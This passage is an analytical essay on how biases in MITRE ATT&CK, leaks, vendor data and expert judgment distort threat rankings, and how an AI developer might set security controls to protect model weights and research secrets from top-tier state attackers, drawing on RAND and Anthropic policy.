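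It is a poor reason to stop there. Joyce was talking about big corporate networks, most of which can't keep out a patient intruder. Attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, so the methods on record partly reflect how weak past victims' defenses were. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state breaks into 100 companies, 95 of them with stolen passwords and five with more sophisticated methods. The sophisticated methods make up 5% of the record, but they may make up almost all the attacks that could still succeed against a company that has made password theft nearly impossible.

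Kaspersky's findings are consistent with this. It found the firmware module on only a few victims and concluded that the group probably kept it for the most valuable ones, or for very unusual circumstances. The group used its first program largely to decide which victims would get its better tools.

The count of 20 chances to detect familiar techniques assumes that the defender's sensors keep working, but an unusual technique can also undermine those sensors. GrayFish controlled every stage of Windows startup, kept its modules encrypted in the registry and left no malicious program files on the disk. Ordinary actions such as recording keystrokes would still have taken place, but the software meant to detect them was running on a system that the attackers controlled.

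Joyce also had a reason to play down zero-days, because critics were accusing the agency of hoarding them. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016), a blog post written after the first Shadow Brokers release, makes that accusation and quotes his remarks. The leak doesn't prove him wrong, because an agency can own many zero-days and seldom need one. According to Kaspersky's report, Equation had used at least four exploits before the software makers knew of the flaws.

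### Old tools from one country

Leaks avoid some of the filters that shape ATT&CK, but they contain only what a particular thief or insider could reach. According to The Intercept's sources, the NSA did not fully tell even its own operators what they were scanning for, because only a small circle knew about Stuxnet. An agency that divides its secrets this carefully may well have stored its most sensitive tools where the Shadow Brokers did not reach them.

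Both large leaks also came from the United States, and nothing as detailed has emerged from inside a Russian or Chinese intelligence service. Leaks from the Russian contractor NTC Vulkan in 2023 and the Chinese contractor i-Soon in 2024 revealed a lot about how those governments buy hacking services, but contractors' files are a poor guide to what an intelligence service builds for its own top-priority targets. Using Equation to judge what the Russian and Chinese services can do assumes that they work at a similar level, which is plausible for some of their operations and unproven for the rest.

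This evidence is also old. The NSA files seem to date from 2013, and fast16 can't run on Windows 7 or anything newer. Several of the leaked methods relied on Windows features that Microsoft has since changed. The files contain almost nothing about attacks on cloud services, which hold much of what a spy would want today. They are good evidence that a capable state once had methods years ahead of the public record, but they can't show how large that lead is in 2026 or which methods make it up.

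## Why technique counts mislead and how far other data correct them

Teams rank techniques by counts such as the number of groups that use a technique, reports that mention it or alerts it triggers. Each count depends on both how often attackers use the technique and how likely a use is to be recorded, and a short formula separates these two factors.

### What goes into a count

For any technique, the number of records to expect is a sum over the types of attacker:

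expected records = sum over attacker types of (operations × share of operations using the technique × chance that a use reaches the record)

For ATT&CK, the last factor is the chance that a use of a technique passes all four stages of selection. If each use has a 50% chance of passing each stage it reaches, only about 6% of uses end up in the catalogue.

Imagine a year with two types of attacker and two techniques. Criminals run 1,000 operations and states run 50. All the numbers are invented.

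| | Malicious attachment | Firmware implant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criminal operations using it | 60% | 0% |
| Share of state operations using it | 20% | 40% |
| Actual uses by criminals | 600 | 0 |
| Actual uses by states | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that a use reaches the record | 10% | 1% |
| Expected records, all attackers | 61 | 0.2 |
| Expected records, states only | 1 | 0.2 |

Attackers use attachments about 30 times as often as implants (610 uses against 20), but attachments appear in the record 305 times as often. The recorded ratio is ten times too high because the use of an attachment is ten times as likely to be recorded as the use of an implant.

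A company worried only about states would leave out the criminals. That removes 60 of the 61 attachment records, leaving one attachment record and 0.2 implant records. Attachments still look five times as common as implants, although states used implants twice as often, because a state's attachment is ten times as likely to be recorded as its implant. Filtering by attacker corrects the mix of operations but not this difference in recording.

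In principle, a team could correct for this by dividing each count by the chance that a use reaches the record. For states, that gives the true figures of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 attachments and 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20 implants. But nobody knows these chances for real techniques, and 0.2 is an expected count, whereas actual counts are whole numbers. If each of the 20 implants has an independent 1% chance of reaching the record, the record will contain none about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and the corrected estimate will then also be zero.

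An empty record is weak evidence against a technique's use. If each use has a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of an empty record falls below 5% after 29 uses. If the chance of discovery is 1%, that takes about 300 uses, six times the number of operations that states run in the example. Real discoveries also come in clusters. Once Kaspersky could recognise the Equation group's tools, it found some 500 victims. Clustering makes long gaps in a record more likely, so an empty record is even weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

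Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) nevertheless used such counts to set priorities for defenders. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, they studied 667 reports that ATT&CK cites and found 10,370 mentions of techniques. Of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques, 19 accounted for 37.3% of the mentions, and the researchers urge organisations to defend against those 19 first. That is reasonable advice for stopping common attacks, and some of the concentration must be real, because attackers repeat what works. But large differences in visibility would also concentrate the mentions, even if attackers used techniques more evenly.

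Rahman and Williams (2022), in *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, analysed the entries for 115 groups and 484 pieces of malware. They left out entries with fewer than three techniques, which removed the least documented attackers. They found that attackers used the most techniques for exploring a network and avoiding detection, and recommended prioritising both categories. But ATT&CK lists more techniques under these two goals than under most others, so an attacker who picked techniques at random would also use many of them. Rahman and Williams call their results an approximation based on public documents, and ask organisations to publish what they see in their own networks.

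### One entry per group

A group's ATT&CK page lists a technique once, whether the group used it in one operation or a thousand. Ranking techniques by number of groups therefore reflects how many groups are known to use each one, and is a poor guide to how often they use it.

The length of a group's page also depends on how many reports exist on the group. If each report has a 10% chance of revealing a particular technique that the group uses, the chance that the technique appears on the page after *n* reports is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

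| Reports on the group | Chance that its page lists the technique |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 30 | 96% |

If two groups use the same 50 techniques but one has two reports and the other has 30, the first group's page will list nine or ten techniques and the second's about 48. A reader would probably take the second group for the more versatile attacker. Groups in the 2024 catalogue average roughly six reports, so on these assumptions the average page would omit more than half of the group's techniques.

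The real figures are probably worse. Reports on the same group often repeat each other, so 30 reports may contain only ten independent observations of its activity. Some techniques are also much harder to notice. If each report has a 1% chance of revealing a firmware implant, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 30 independent reports will reveal it.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the number of species at two sites but have searched one for longer. They can compare equal-sized samples from both sites instead. An analyst could do the same with ATT&CK by taking, say, five random reports for each group and counting the techniques they mention. This would make it easier to compare a famous group with an obscure one, but it wouldn't help with techniques that investigators rarely notice in any group.

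### Estimating the missing groups

Researchers can estimate the total number of attackers from the overlap between two lists of them. The NSA's list lacked the figures for this, but they exist for ATT&CK and Malpedia.

According to Saha and colleagues, ATT&CK had 152 groups, Malpedia had 800 and 145 were in both. Malpedia therefore had 95.4% of ATT&CK's groups. If it also had 95.4% of all groups, the total would be:

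152 × 800 ÷ 145 ≈ 839

The two catalogues contain 807 different groups between them, so only about 32 would be missing. This is far too optimistic, for two reasons.

The lists of groups in ATT&CK and Malpedia aren't independent, because both depend on published reports. Of the 930 report addresses in ATT&CK, 522 are also in Malpedia. A group that many companies write about is likely to be in both catalogues, and a group that appears only in one obscure blog post may be in neither.

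Suppose 500 groups are conspicuous and 500 are discreet. One catalogue includes 60% of the conspicuous groups and 4% of the discreet ones, for a total of 320. A larger catalogue includes 90% and 10%, for a total of 500. If the two choose independently within each category, 272 groups will be in both. Even then, the formula gives 320 × 500 ÷ 272, or about 588 groups, when there are really 1,000.

The other problem is that some groups may have no chance of being on either list. If there were another 500 groups that nobody could detect, the estimate would still be 588, because none of the figures in the calculation would change. Comparing public catalogues cannot reveal such groups, however many are compared.

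Some errors push the estimate up instead. Malpedia may list one attacker under two names, and the researchers may have failed to match a group that the catalogues name differently. If 100 of Malpedia's 800 groups were duplicates of others on its list, the estimate would fall to about 734, below the number of entries in the two catalogues.

The same formula suggests that the catalogues cover report addresses much less completely than groups. The catalogues cite 16,107 addresses between them, and the estimated total is about 28,000 (930 × 15,699 ÷ 522). A group needs only one report to be listed, so a catalogue can include almost every publicly known group and still omit much of what companies have published about them. The number of groups in a catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how well it describes them.

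### Rankings from alerts and investigations

Other data on techniques avoid some of ATT&CK's stages of selection. Two projects are particularly useful because they are large and count different things.

Cyentia, which analyses security data, and Tidal Cyber, which sells software based on ATT&CK, combined 22 public sources of technique statistics from 2022 and 2023. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* converts the statistics to a single version of ATT&CK and removes duplicates. Thirty-six percent of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques did not appear in any of the 22 sources.

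Cyentia treats these techniques as blind spots. Some surely are, but attackers may rarely use others, and a source that publishes only its most common techniques would leave out the rest even if it had seen them. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Companies that investigate intrusions or run security for clients reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on telemetry or public information. Investigators can reconstruct a whole intrusion, including steps that triggered no alert. They may also see more complicated intrusions, because clients are more likely to call them about serious ones. Either way, a team that relies only on product alerts will list fewer techniques.

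Combining 22 sources reduces the influence of any one company's customers and sensors. It doesn't fill gaps that the companies share, and the sources include only companies that chose to publish their figures.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research programme funded by member organisations, collects detections directly. Its *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024) covers more than a million events over 26 months. The partners included the security company Fortinet, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business. These data can include events that nobody considered worth a report, which removes much of the reporting bias.

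The three sources produce different rankings.

| Rank | ATT&CK group pages (2024) | Cyentia | Sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious File | Account Discovery | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| 2 | Ingress Tool Transfer | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Obfuscated Files or Information |
| 3 | Spearphishing Attachment | System Owner/User Discovery | Ingress Tool Transfer |

The rankings disagree partly because they divide techniques differently. The ATT&CK column counts sub-techniques separately, so Command and Scripting Interpreter is split into PowerShell (69 groups), the Windows command shell (60) and others. Command and Scripting Interpreter might well come first in that column too if it were counted as one technique.

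Other differences can't be explained this way. Phishing is a leading way into networks in Cyentia's analysis and on the group pages, but it isn't among the top 15 techniques in Sightings. Neither is Valid Accounts (stolen or misused logins), which Cyentia found to be the most common technique for both getting into networks and moving around inside them. This is most likely because machines generated most of the events in Sightings. A security product can easily label a program that hides its files or changes Windows settings, but a login with a stolen password looks like any other login.

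The Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges that nobody checked most of the labels by hand, so the data may contain many false alarms and missed techniques. It also acknowledges that if an intruder uses a stolen account to run PowerShell, one analyst may record only the use of the account and another only the use of PowerShell. The center asks contributors to record both but relies on them to do so.

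Counting events also gives more weight to noisy attacks, because a single ransomware attack that encrypts 500 computers may produce 500 events. Encrypting data ranks 11th, and spreading through removable media, such as USB sticks, ranks 12th. Removable media probably ranks that high largely because of old worms that copy themselves automatically.

The ranking also changes over time. Scheduled Task/Job, in which an intruder sets a program to run at a chosen time, led the center's previous ranking but is missing from the new top 15. Attackers may be using it less, but the center warns that such changes may reflect what defenders have become able to detect. A different mix of contributors could also change the ranking.

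Sightings is a better guide than group pages to what a typical company's security software will detect. It is much less helpful for studying state attackers who take care to avoid detection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense states that its data contain only events that somebody found, and an automatic alert rarely establishes who the attacker was. The center's *2025 Impact Report* asks for more contributors, but more alerts from similar products would leave the same gaps.

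### What paying customers see

Security companies keep most of their findings for subscribers, so private reports might fill the gaps in public ones. Outsiders can seldom check this, because high-end subscriptions cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year and contracts forbid sharing. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) gained access for *A different cup of TI?* when one of them worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of the leading vendors.

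The researchers collected 7,308 private reports from 2013 to 2018, containing 420,173 indicators of compromise (network addresses, website domains and file fingerprints). Both vendors tracked 22 of the same attackers. If each had a nearly complete view of those attackers, the two vendors' indicators should have largely matched.

On average, the two vendors shared only 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file fingerprints they listed for an attacker. The highest overlap for any attacker was 21%, for network addresses. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one typically listed it more than a month after the other, though this result rests on only 44 indicators.

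In a five-month sample from 2018 covering all attackers, the vendor with more indicators had 13% of the other vendor's indicators, and the other vendor had 1.3% of the first's. The method used for Malpedia and ATT&CK puts their combined share at about 14% of all the indicators there were to find. Unlike the estimate for Malpedia and ATT&CK, this one is probably too low, because vendors with different customers see different victims, which makes the overlap smaller than chance would produce. Even so, neither vendor can have seen close to all the indicators.

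The study measured overlap in indicators, and techniques might overlap much more. An attacker can rent a new server for every victim while using the same methods each time, so two vendors could describe identical behaviour without reporting any of the same addresses. The researchers also saw only the topics that one customer had paid for, had no independent list of what the attackers had used, and relied on a public table to match the vendors' names for attackers. Their data are at least eight years old.

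Private reports seem to include some activity that public ones leave out. Civil society was the third most common target in the private reports, after government and military organisations and financial services, but companies rarely gave it priority in the free reports that Maschmeyer and colleagues studied. The two studies classify targets differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that companies knew about more attacks on civil society than they chose to publicise.

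The researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid reports, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Most cared more about avoiding false alarms than about missed attacks, because false alarms took up their analysts' time. A vendor that sells to such customers has a reason to keep its list short. Customers also had few ways to tell a good vendor from a bad one. After an advanced attacker targeted one bank, the bank's intelligence team asked four vendors about the attacker and compared their answers with its own evidence. One vendor knew nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right.

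An organisation that can afford several subscriptions will learn about operations that aren't in ATT&CK, but no subscription can include an operation that its vendor never detected.

### What a coverage score measures

A coverage score leaves out techniques that ATT&CK doesn't list and treats the rest as equally important. Suppose a team in the invented example can stop every malicious attachment but no firmware implants. It covers one of two techniques, so its score is 50%. Weighting the techniques by their number of public records raises the score to 99.7% (61 out of 61.2). But if only states attack the team, it can stop 33% of the attachments and implants it faces (10 out of 30). The weighted score is then more misleading than the unweighted one.

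Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the detection rules behind the ATT&CK scores of three widely used security products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. A rule describes activity that should raise an alert, such as a particular program starting with unusual options, and is usually labelled with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The researchers used a version of the catalogue with 191 techniques and didn't count sub-techniques.

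| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a technique label | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Share of techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Share with at least one high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

The risk scores combine how serious an attack would be with how likely the alert is to be genuine. Analysts have limited time and tend to look at high-risk alerts first. For Splunk and Elastic, about half of the covered techniques had only rules whose alerts an analyst might never get to.

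Adding technique labels to rules can also easily raise a product's score without improving the product. A single Splunk rule about PowerShell carries six labels. Sigma, a collection of volunteer-written rules, covered 79% of techniques, well above any of the commercial products, but its rules don't all go through the same quality checks.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques (28%). The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these to work out why. They found no effective way to detect 21 of them, often because normal activity looks the same. Another 13 target systems other than the computers these products monitor, and eight take place on outside platforms such as social media. Three involve hardware or firmware that the products can't observe. No vendor could honestly reach 100%, and a careful state attacker might choose some of the techniques it would have to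 leave out.

Buying a second product helps somewhat. Together, the three products had rules for 72% of the techniques, compared with 55% for the best single product. But they devote most of their rules to similar techniques. The correlations between their rankings of techniques ranged from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Scores from different vendors aren't comparable either, because the vendors label the same activity differently. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a malware family or a software flaw, that at least two products had rules for. The products had no technique label in common for 19 of these threats, and they agreed completely on only one. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since two rules can detect different parts of one attack. But Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a Windows program that looks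 up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the activity as an attacker controlling the computer, while Splunk labelled it as an attacker stealing data, so nearly the same detection raises each product's score for a different technique.

When Virkud and colleagues discussed the results with MITRE, one employee argued that inconsistent labels might not matter, and that buyers should examine how a product detects something instead of relying on its coverage score. MITRE staff also said the most common misunderstanding was to treat ATT&CK as a complete list of attacks, when it may lack new methods used by advanced attackers. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage, and understood 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

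The study didn't test whether the products catch attacks. A product may detect a technique through machine learning or a more general rule, and an existing rule may fail when an attacker changes one detail. The researchers collected the rules four years ago, and the vendors may have changed them since. Newer rules could change the percentages considerably, but two companies could still mean different things by the same label, and techniques that MITRE hasn't listed would still be missing.

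*A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) sets out the year's plans for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center plans to find out which logs and how much context a team needs before it can claim to cover a technique. It also plans a new method for ranking techniques. The score will depend partly on how often each technique appears in public vendor reports, and partly on how much defenders can do about it, based on MITRE's published detection advice and countermeasures. A firmware implant could easily rank low on both, because few reports mention it and few countermeasures exist. Organisations will be able to adjust the results to their own threats, so a team that expects state attackers can move such techniques up the list.

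The center is also developing a score for how hard a detection is to evade. It would distinguish a rule that matches the name of one hacking tool, which an intruder can change in seconds, from a rule that detects something the intruder has to do with any tool. A coverage score gives both rules the same credit. A team defending against a capable state would learn more from the evasion score, though only about behaviour that somebody already knows to look for.

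## Setting security requirements at AI developers facing top-tier states

RAND's definition of an OC5 operation includes operators whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art. ATT&CK contains only public information, so it can establish a minimum for what such attackers can do, but not a maximum. An AI developer that expects a top-tier state to want its models needs other grounds for deciding how much security is enough.

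There are examples of states having such a lead, though the definition alone doesn't prove that any does. Differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by studying how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form, became public in the late 1980s. According to RAND, IBM had found it by 1974, and by then the NSA already knew about it and had not disclosed it. Anyone who designed a cipher to resist only published attacks was more than a decade behind.

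### Two lists of controls for the same weights

A developer might keep a model's weights in a data centre, serve the model to customers over the internet and let its researchers experiment on it. Its security team could start from the techniques that appear most often in ATT&CK, or from the weights and ask how an attacker could obtain them.

On the 2024 group pages, the most common techniques included Malicious File, Spearphishing Attachment, PowerShell, the Windows command shell and Ingress Tool Transfer (copying tools onto a machine the attacker already controls). Pennington's course for MITRE explains how to turn such techniques into recommendations. The team looks up how attackers use each one and what defences exist, then picks those that suit its budget, its existing tools and its staff. The result might be this frequency list:

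- Train staff to recognise suspicious emails, and open attachments in an isolated test system before delivering them.
- Run antivirus and EDR software on every computer.
- Restrict which programs and scripts can run, and log the commands people type.
- Block hacking tools as they enter the network.
- Require physical security keys for logins, because Cyentia's ranking puts stolen logins near the top.

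Pennington's worked example similarly recommends more training, continued antivirus and wider testing of attachments. Its imaginary organisation accepts the risk of Supply Chain Compromise and Component Firmware, which it considers "beyond our capability and resources to stop or detect". A company of ordinary means may have no better option, but a developer facing a top-tier state has more reason to worry about these two techniques, because they are among those that best fit what Kaspersky found the Equation group doing.

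To start from the weights, the team has to find every copy. There will be some in the memory of the chips that run the model, some in backups and perhaps some on researchers' machines. The team then works out who and what can reach each copy, and every way the data could leave. RAND's benchmarks include most of the controls that follow. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed against OC1 to OC5. The route list keeps the precautions above and adds these:

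- Keep as few copies as possible, on dedicated machines, and track them all.
- Give people and programs access only through narrow interfaces that can't hand over the whole file, and require a second person to approve anything sensitive.
- Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave.
- Keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running.
- Guard the buildings and search them for unauthorised devices.
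- Check the security of the companies that supply chips, servers and software.
- Vet staff, and watch for signs that someone is bribing or threatening them.
- Limit and monitor customers' queries, since enough answers could help an outsider copy the model.

| Route to the weights | What the frequency list offers | What the route list adds |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email attachment | Training, attachment testing, antivirus | Weights on dedicated machines |
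| Stolen login | Security keys | A second person's approval |
| Software flaw that only the attacker knows | A chance of noticing later steps | Less software near the weights, hardware limits on what can leave |
| Tampered chip or server | Almost nothing | Checks on suppliers and equipment |
| Intruder in the building | Almost nothing | Guards, searches, encryption |
| Bribed or blackmailed employee | Logs of unusual commands | Narrow interfaces, vetting, a second person's approval |
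| Forgotten copy of the weights | Almost nothing | A record of every copy |
| Queries that help an outsider copy the model | Nothing | Limits and monitoring |

The gaps have different causes. ATT&CK has techniques for tampered hardware and for devices that an intruder plugs in, but so few group pages include them that they don't appear on the frequency list. Bribery mostly happens away from computers, and an employee who copies files they are allowed to open may leave nothing unusual in the logs. Installing updates, the usual defence against known flaws, doesn't protect against a flaw that the software's maker hasn't found.

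The few public cases of escaped weights don't match the frequency list either. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and both apparently got out through someone with legitimate access. As far as anyone knows, neither case involved a spy, so they offer little evidence about states. But they show that weights can escape without any of the techniques that dominate ATT&CK.

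Some controls on the route list, such as a hardware device that limits how fast data can leave, also work no matter how the attacker got in. RAND expects frontier models to take up terabytes of storage. If the weights fill two terabytes, an intruder with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 27 minutes. With the device limiting transfers to one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days. The limit fails if someone tampers with the device or carries out a drive, so the team still needs the other controls.

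RAND's experts argued heatedly about this limit. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The developer of a popular model has to send customers a lot of text, so the device must let more data through, which also lets a thief steal data faster. The limit also does almost nothing to protect research secrets. A valuable idea might fit into two kilobytes, which would pass through in two thousandths of a second, and an employee could also memorize it.

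### How RAND arrived at 38 attack vectors, then 44

RAND calls each way of getting closer to the weights an attack vector. ATT&CK influenced RAND's list of these vectors, but the researchers did not use ATT&CK's structure because they wanted to focus on weight theft. They took candidates mainly from published literature and interviewees' suggestions, then looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real system.

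RAND also accepted some vectors without such evidence, mostly attacks specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought they were at an early stage but likely. It accepted a few advanced ones because several experts testified that states had used them in cases that never became public.

RAND asked the experts to rate each of the 38 vectors from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, and accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and the risk. The experts gave estimates, commented on drafts and debated the scores in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND then chose scores that reflected the centre of opinion, without calculating a strict average.

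These scores are easy to misread because a developer with strong defences should be harder to attack than the company RAND assumed, but may also face many attempts. If each operation has a 20% chance of success, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent operations will succeed.

The scores help a developer see what it would miss by planning only for criminals. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely to be infeasible at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5.

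For their 2026 report on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from the 38 vectors and held a workshop with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. They also drew on interviews, published cases and their own experience of intelligence operations. To qualify, a vector had to bring an attacker closer to the secret, be feasible and require defences that other vectors didn't. It also had to differ from the 2024 version or need adapting, and professionals had to be able to tell it clearly apart from the rest.

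| Type of attack vector | Model weights (2024) | Research secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, stolen credentials and weak access controls | 15 | 10 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 5 |
| Recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people | 5 | 7 |
| Surveillance and unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Six of the 44 entries are new, including former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The total also rose by six, but this is a coincidence, because the researchers merged, split or dropped some older entries. For example, access to large numbers of unknown software flaws no longer has its own entry. The counts therefore don't measure danger. The change in emphasis is still reasonable, since a secret that fits into a short conversation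 can leak in ways that terabytes of weights can't. The workshop participants ranked human intelligence, the recruiting and deceiving of people, as the most important threat.

### Do experts escape the bias?

RAND's researchers warn that an analysis based only on detected operations "would systematically underestimate" advanced attacks. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Consulting these experts improves on ATT&CK by adding attacks that were detected but not published.

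Expert judgment doesn't add undetected operations to the evidence, unless the expert's own side carried them out. An official who knows from experience what American agencies can do may reasonably guess that China's can do the same, without having observed China doing it.

Most of the experts also had less access to secret information. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, six were government staff specialising in national security and information security. The others came mainly from AI companies and the security industry, where people learn about state attackers largely from public reports, private subscriptions and incidents at their own employers. If one expert knows of a secret case and rates an attack 5, while four who have never heard of it rate it 2, the average is 2.6, which is much closer to the uninformed ratings than to the informed one.

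RAND corrected for this in one direction by disregarding claims that an attack was infeasible if there was evidence that someone had done it. There is no similar way to correct for experts who exaggerate attackers' capabilities, because no evidence can show that a secret capability doesn't exist. The scores could therefore be too high as well as too low.

The experts' disagreements suggest that they relied heavily on the public record. They largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about attackers at OC1 to OC3, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. Some thought that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because their opinions differed so widely, a middle score is a poor guide to how much security is enough.

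A score can also obscure disagreement among experts. In the 2026 study, experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middling score could mean that half the experts considered an attack feasible and half didn't, which is different from everyone giving it a 50% chance.

Even well-informed specialists can conflate undetected attacks with undisclosed ones. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, argued in a February 2024 talk that most state attacks are never detected. His evidence was that most entries on leaked NSA target lists don't appear in public disclosures. But some of those targets may have detected an intrusion and not disclosed it, and the NSA may never have breached others.

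Expert judgement is therefore more useful for listing attack vectors than for rating them. One expert who knows of a real case is enough to justify adding a vector, even if the others disagree about how likely it is.

### Briefings, red teams, logs and bug hunting

Government briefings can tell a developer about operations that no company has published, including who is targeting it and what they want. RAND thinks that reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. But an agency's knowledge is incomplete, and it may withhold some of what it knows to protect a source. It may also want a software flaw left unpatched so that it can exploit it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws that aren't publicly known or keep them for its own use, so an American developer could receive an honest briefing that leaves out a flaw in its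 own software.

Red teams look for ways in that are specific to the developer, which no catalogue can list. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. That access partly makes up for the years a state might spend studying the target. But a team of ten working for three months puts in only 2.5 person-years. An operation with 1,000 people, RAND's upper limit for OC5, puts in 2,000 person-years over two years, or 800 times as much.

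Red teams also have to obey the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or threaten a supplier. If they imitate only the groups in ATT&CK, their tests will share the catalogue's bias. A successful test proves that a route is open, but a failed one doesn't rule out routes the team missed.

A developer's own telemetry doesn't depend on anyone's decision to publish, and it covers systems that few other organisations have, such as the clusters that train large models. RAND's SL3 measures include honeypots, which are decoys that no one has a legitimate reason to touch. A fake weights file can raise an alarm even if the intruder used a new method to reach it. The sensors still have blind spots, and a capable intruder may alter the records, so a log with no alerts doesn't rule out a break-in. To guard against tampering, RAND wants hardware to protect the monitoring logs at SL4.

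Vulnerability research, the search for unknown flaws in the developer's own software, lets the team fix weaknesses before anyone uses them. RAND includes it from SL4 upwards. This research is unlikely to find every flaw a state has found. In a 2017 RAND study, the median time between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding the same one was five years. If the chance of discovery is constant, it is about 13% a year. An attacker with 50 such flaws would still have 43 or 44 of them a year later.

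AI tools have since become much better at finding flaws, so the real figure may now be quite different. But attackers can use these tools too. Removing software that the weights don't need is more dependable than searching it for flaws, because removal eliminates even the flaws that neither side has found.

### Known methods or unseen ones

In a lesson on coping with biased sources, Pennington's course advises analysts to "prioritize the known over the unknown". There is a good case for this advice. A team has more reason to defend against a technique that several relevant groups use than to prepare for whatever might fill a gap in the catalogue. Anyone can also imagine one more attack, and no evidence will ever rule it out, so a team that tries to prepare for everything could spend its whole budget on imagined attacks.

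The advice becomes dangerous when a team treats an unrecorded method as unlikely. OC5 attackers are, by definition, expected to use methods that ATT&CK doesn't record.

Preparing for unseen methods is expensive. In 2024, Ladish guessed that security against top-tier states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the model weights to the low tens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the upper levels of protection for research secrets to involve isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. If the attack never comes, the developer will have slowed its research and perhaps driven away staff without any benefit.

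The opposite mistake, too little security, may be impossible to undo. A thief who has the model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. The developer might not even find out about the theft, but it will hear from staff every day about security that gets in their way. A company that learns only from its own experience will therefore tend to spend too little on security.

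Suppose additional controls cost $200 million a year and a theft would cost the company $10 billion. The controls are worth buying if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than two percentage points. If a theft would also do $90 billion of damage to other people, a reduction of more than 0.2 points would justify them for society as a whole. The team can't learn the actual reduction from ATT&CK, or estimate it with much precision from any other source. But people should require less evidence before acting when the possible damage is greater.

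A team can design for unseen methods without guessing them by assuming that some of its controls will fail and arranging the others so that one failure isn't enough to let an attacker in. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. If a large stock of unknown flaws raises the chance per layer to 90%, the figures are 81%, 66% and 43%. Extra layers still help in that case, but much less, and they help even less if they share a supplier or an administrator, because one weakness could then let an attacker through several at once.

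The frequency list is still useful, because even the best attackers often succeed with ordinary methods. Participants in the 2026 study thought amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and poisoned software packages. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a developer can't reach SL5 without the basic measures in SL1, and the experts overwhelmingly agreed that implementing the basics well matters. RAND generally recommends getting one level working properly before moving to the next, although a developer that needs high security within a few years may have to start on the slowest measures early.

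ATT&CK is therefore best used as a minimum. If it lists many groups using a technique, that is a good reason to add a control, but a short list isn't a reason to leave the control out.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include security controls. An earlier version of the policy explained the standard for those controls, under which Anthropic would check that it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal model weights.

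In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-influenced insiders from that standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-influenced insiders. The standard is close to protection against OC3 on RAND's scale, but it leaves out some of the insiders that RAND includes at that level. It doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping a state that targets the company and recruits one of its engineers.

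The 2026 policy goes further for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and says it will keep and analyse logs of all critical development work. These plans may lead to better protection but don't guarantee it.

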